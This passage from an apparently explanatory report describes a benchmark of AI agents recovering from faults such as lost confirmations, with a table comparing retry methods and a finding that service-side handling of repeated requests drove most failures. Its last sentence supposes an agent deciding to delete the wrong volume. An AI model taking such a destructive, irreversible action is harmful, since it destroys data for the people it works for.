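Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. The next table gives the combined recovery rates of the two newer models on four tasks. If a service supports request numbers, it can use them to recognise and ignore repeated requests.

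| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a request number | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying an action is safe if it has not changed anything yet. If the action has already taken effect, checking before retrying avoids many duplicates. When a fault left an action half finished, checking helped with only one of the four tasks. In the other three, the agent could not see the unfinished change or had no suitable way to repair it.

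The low recovery rates reflect both the models' judgement and the surrounding program, which decided how to retry. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise repeated requests, the newer models' recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97% across all 12 tasks. Most of the failures therefore came from how the services handled repeated requests, which the services' operators can change without retraining a model.

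The benchmark uses simulated services and only one fault per run, so recovery may be harder in practice. The faults it tests come from outside the agent, so an agent that handled every lost confirmation correctly could still decide to delete the wrong volume.
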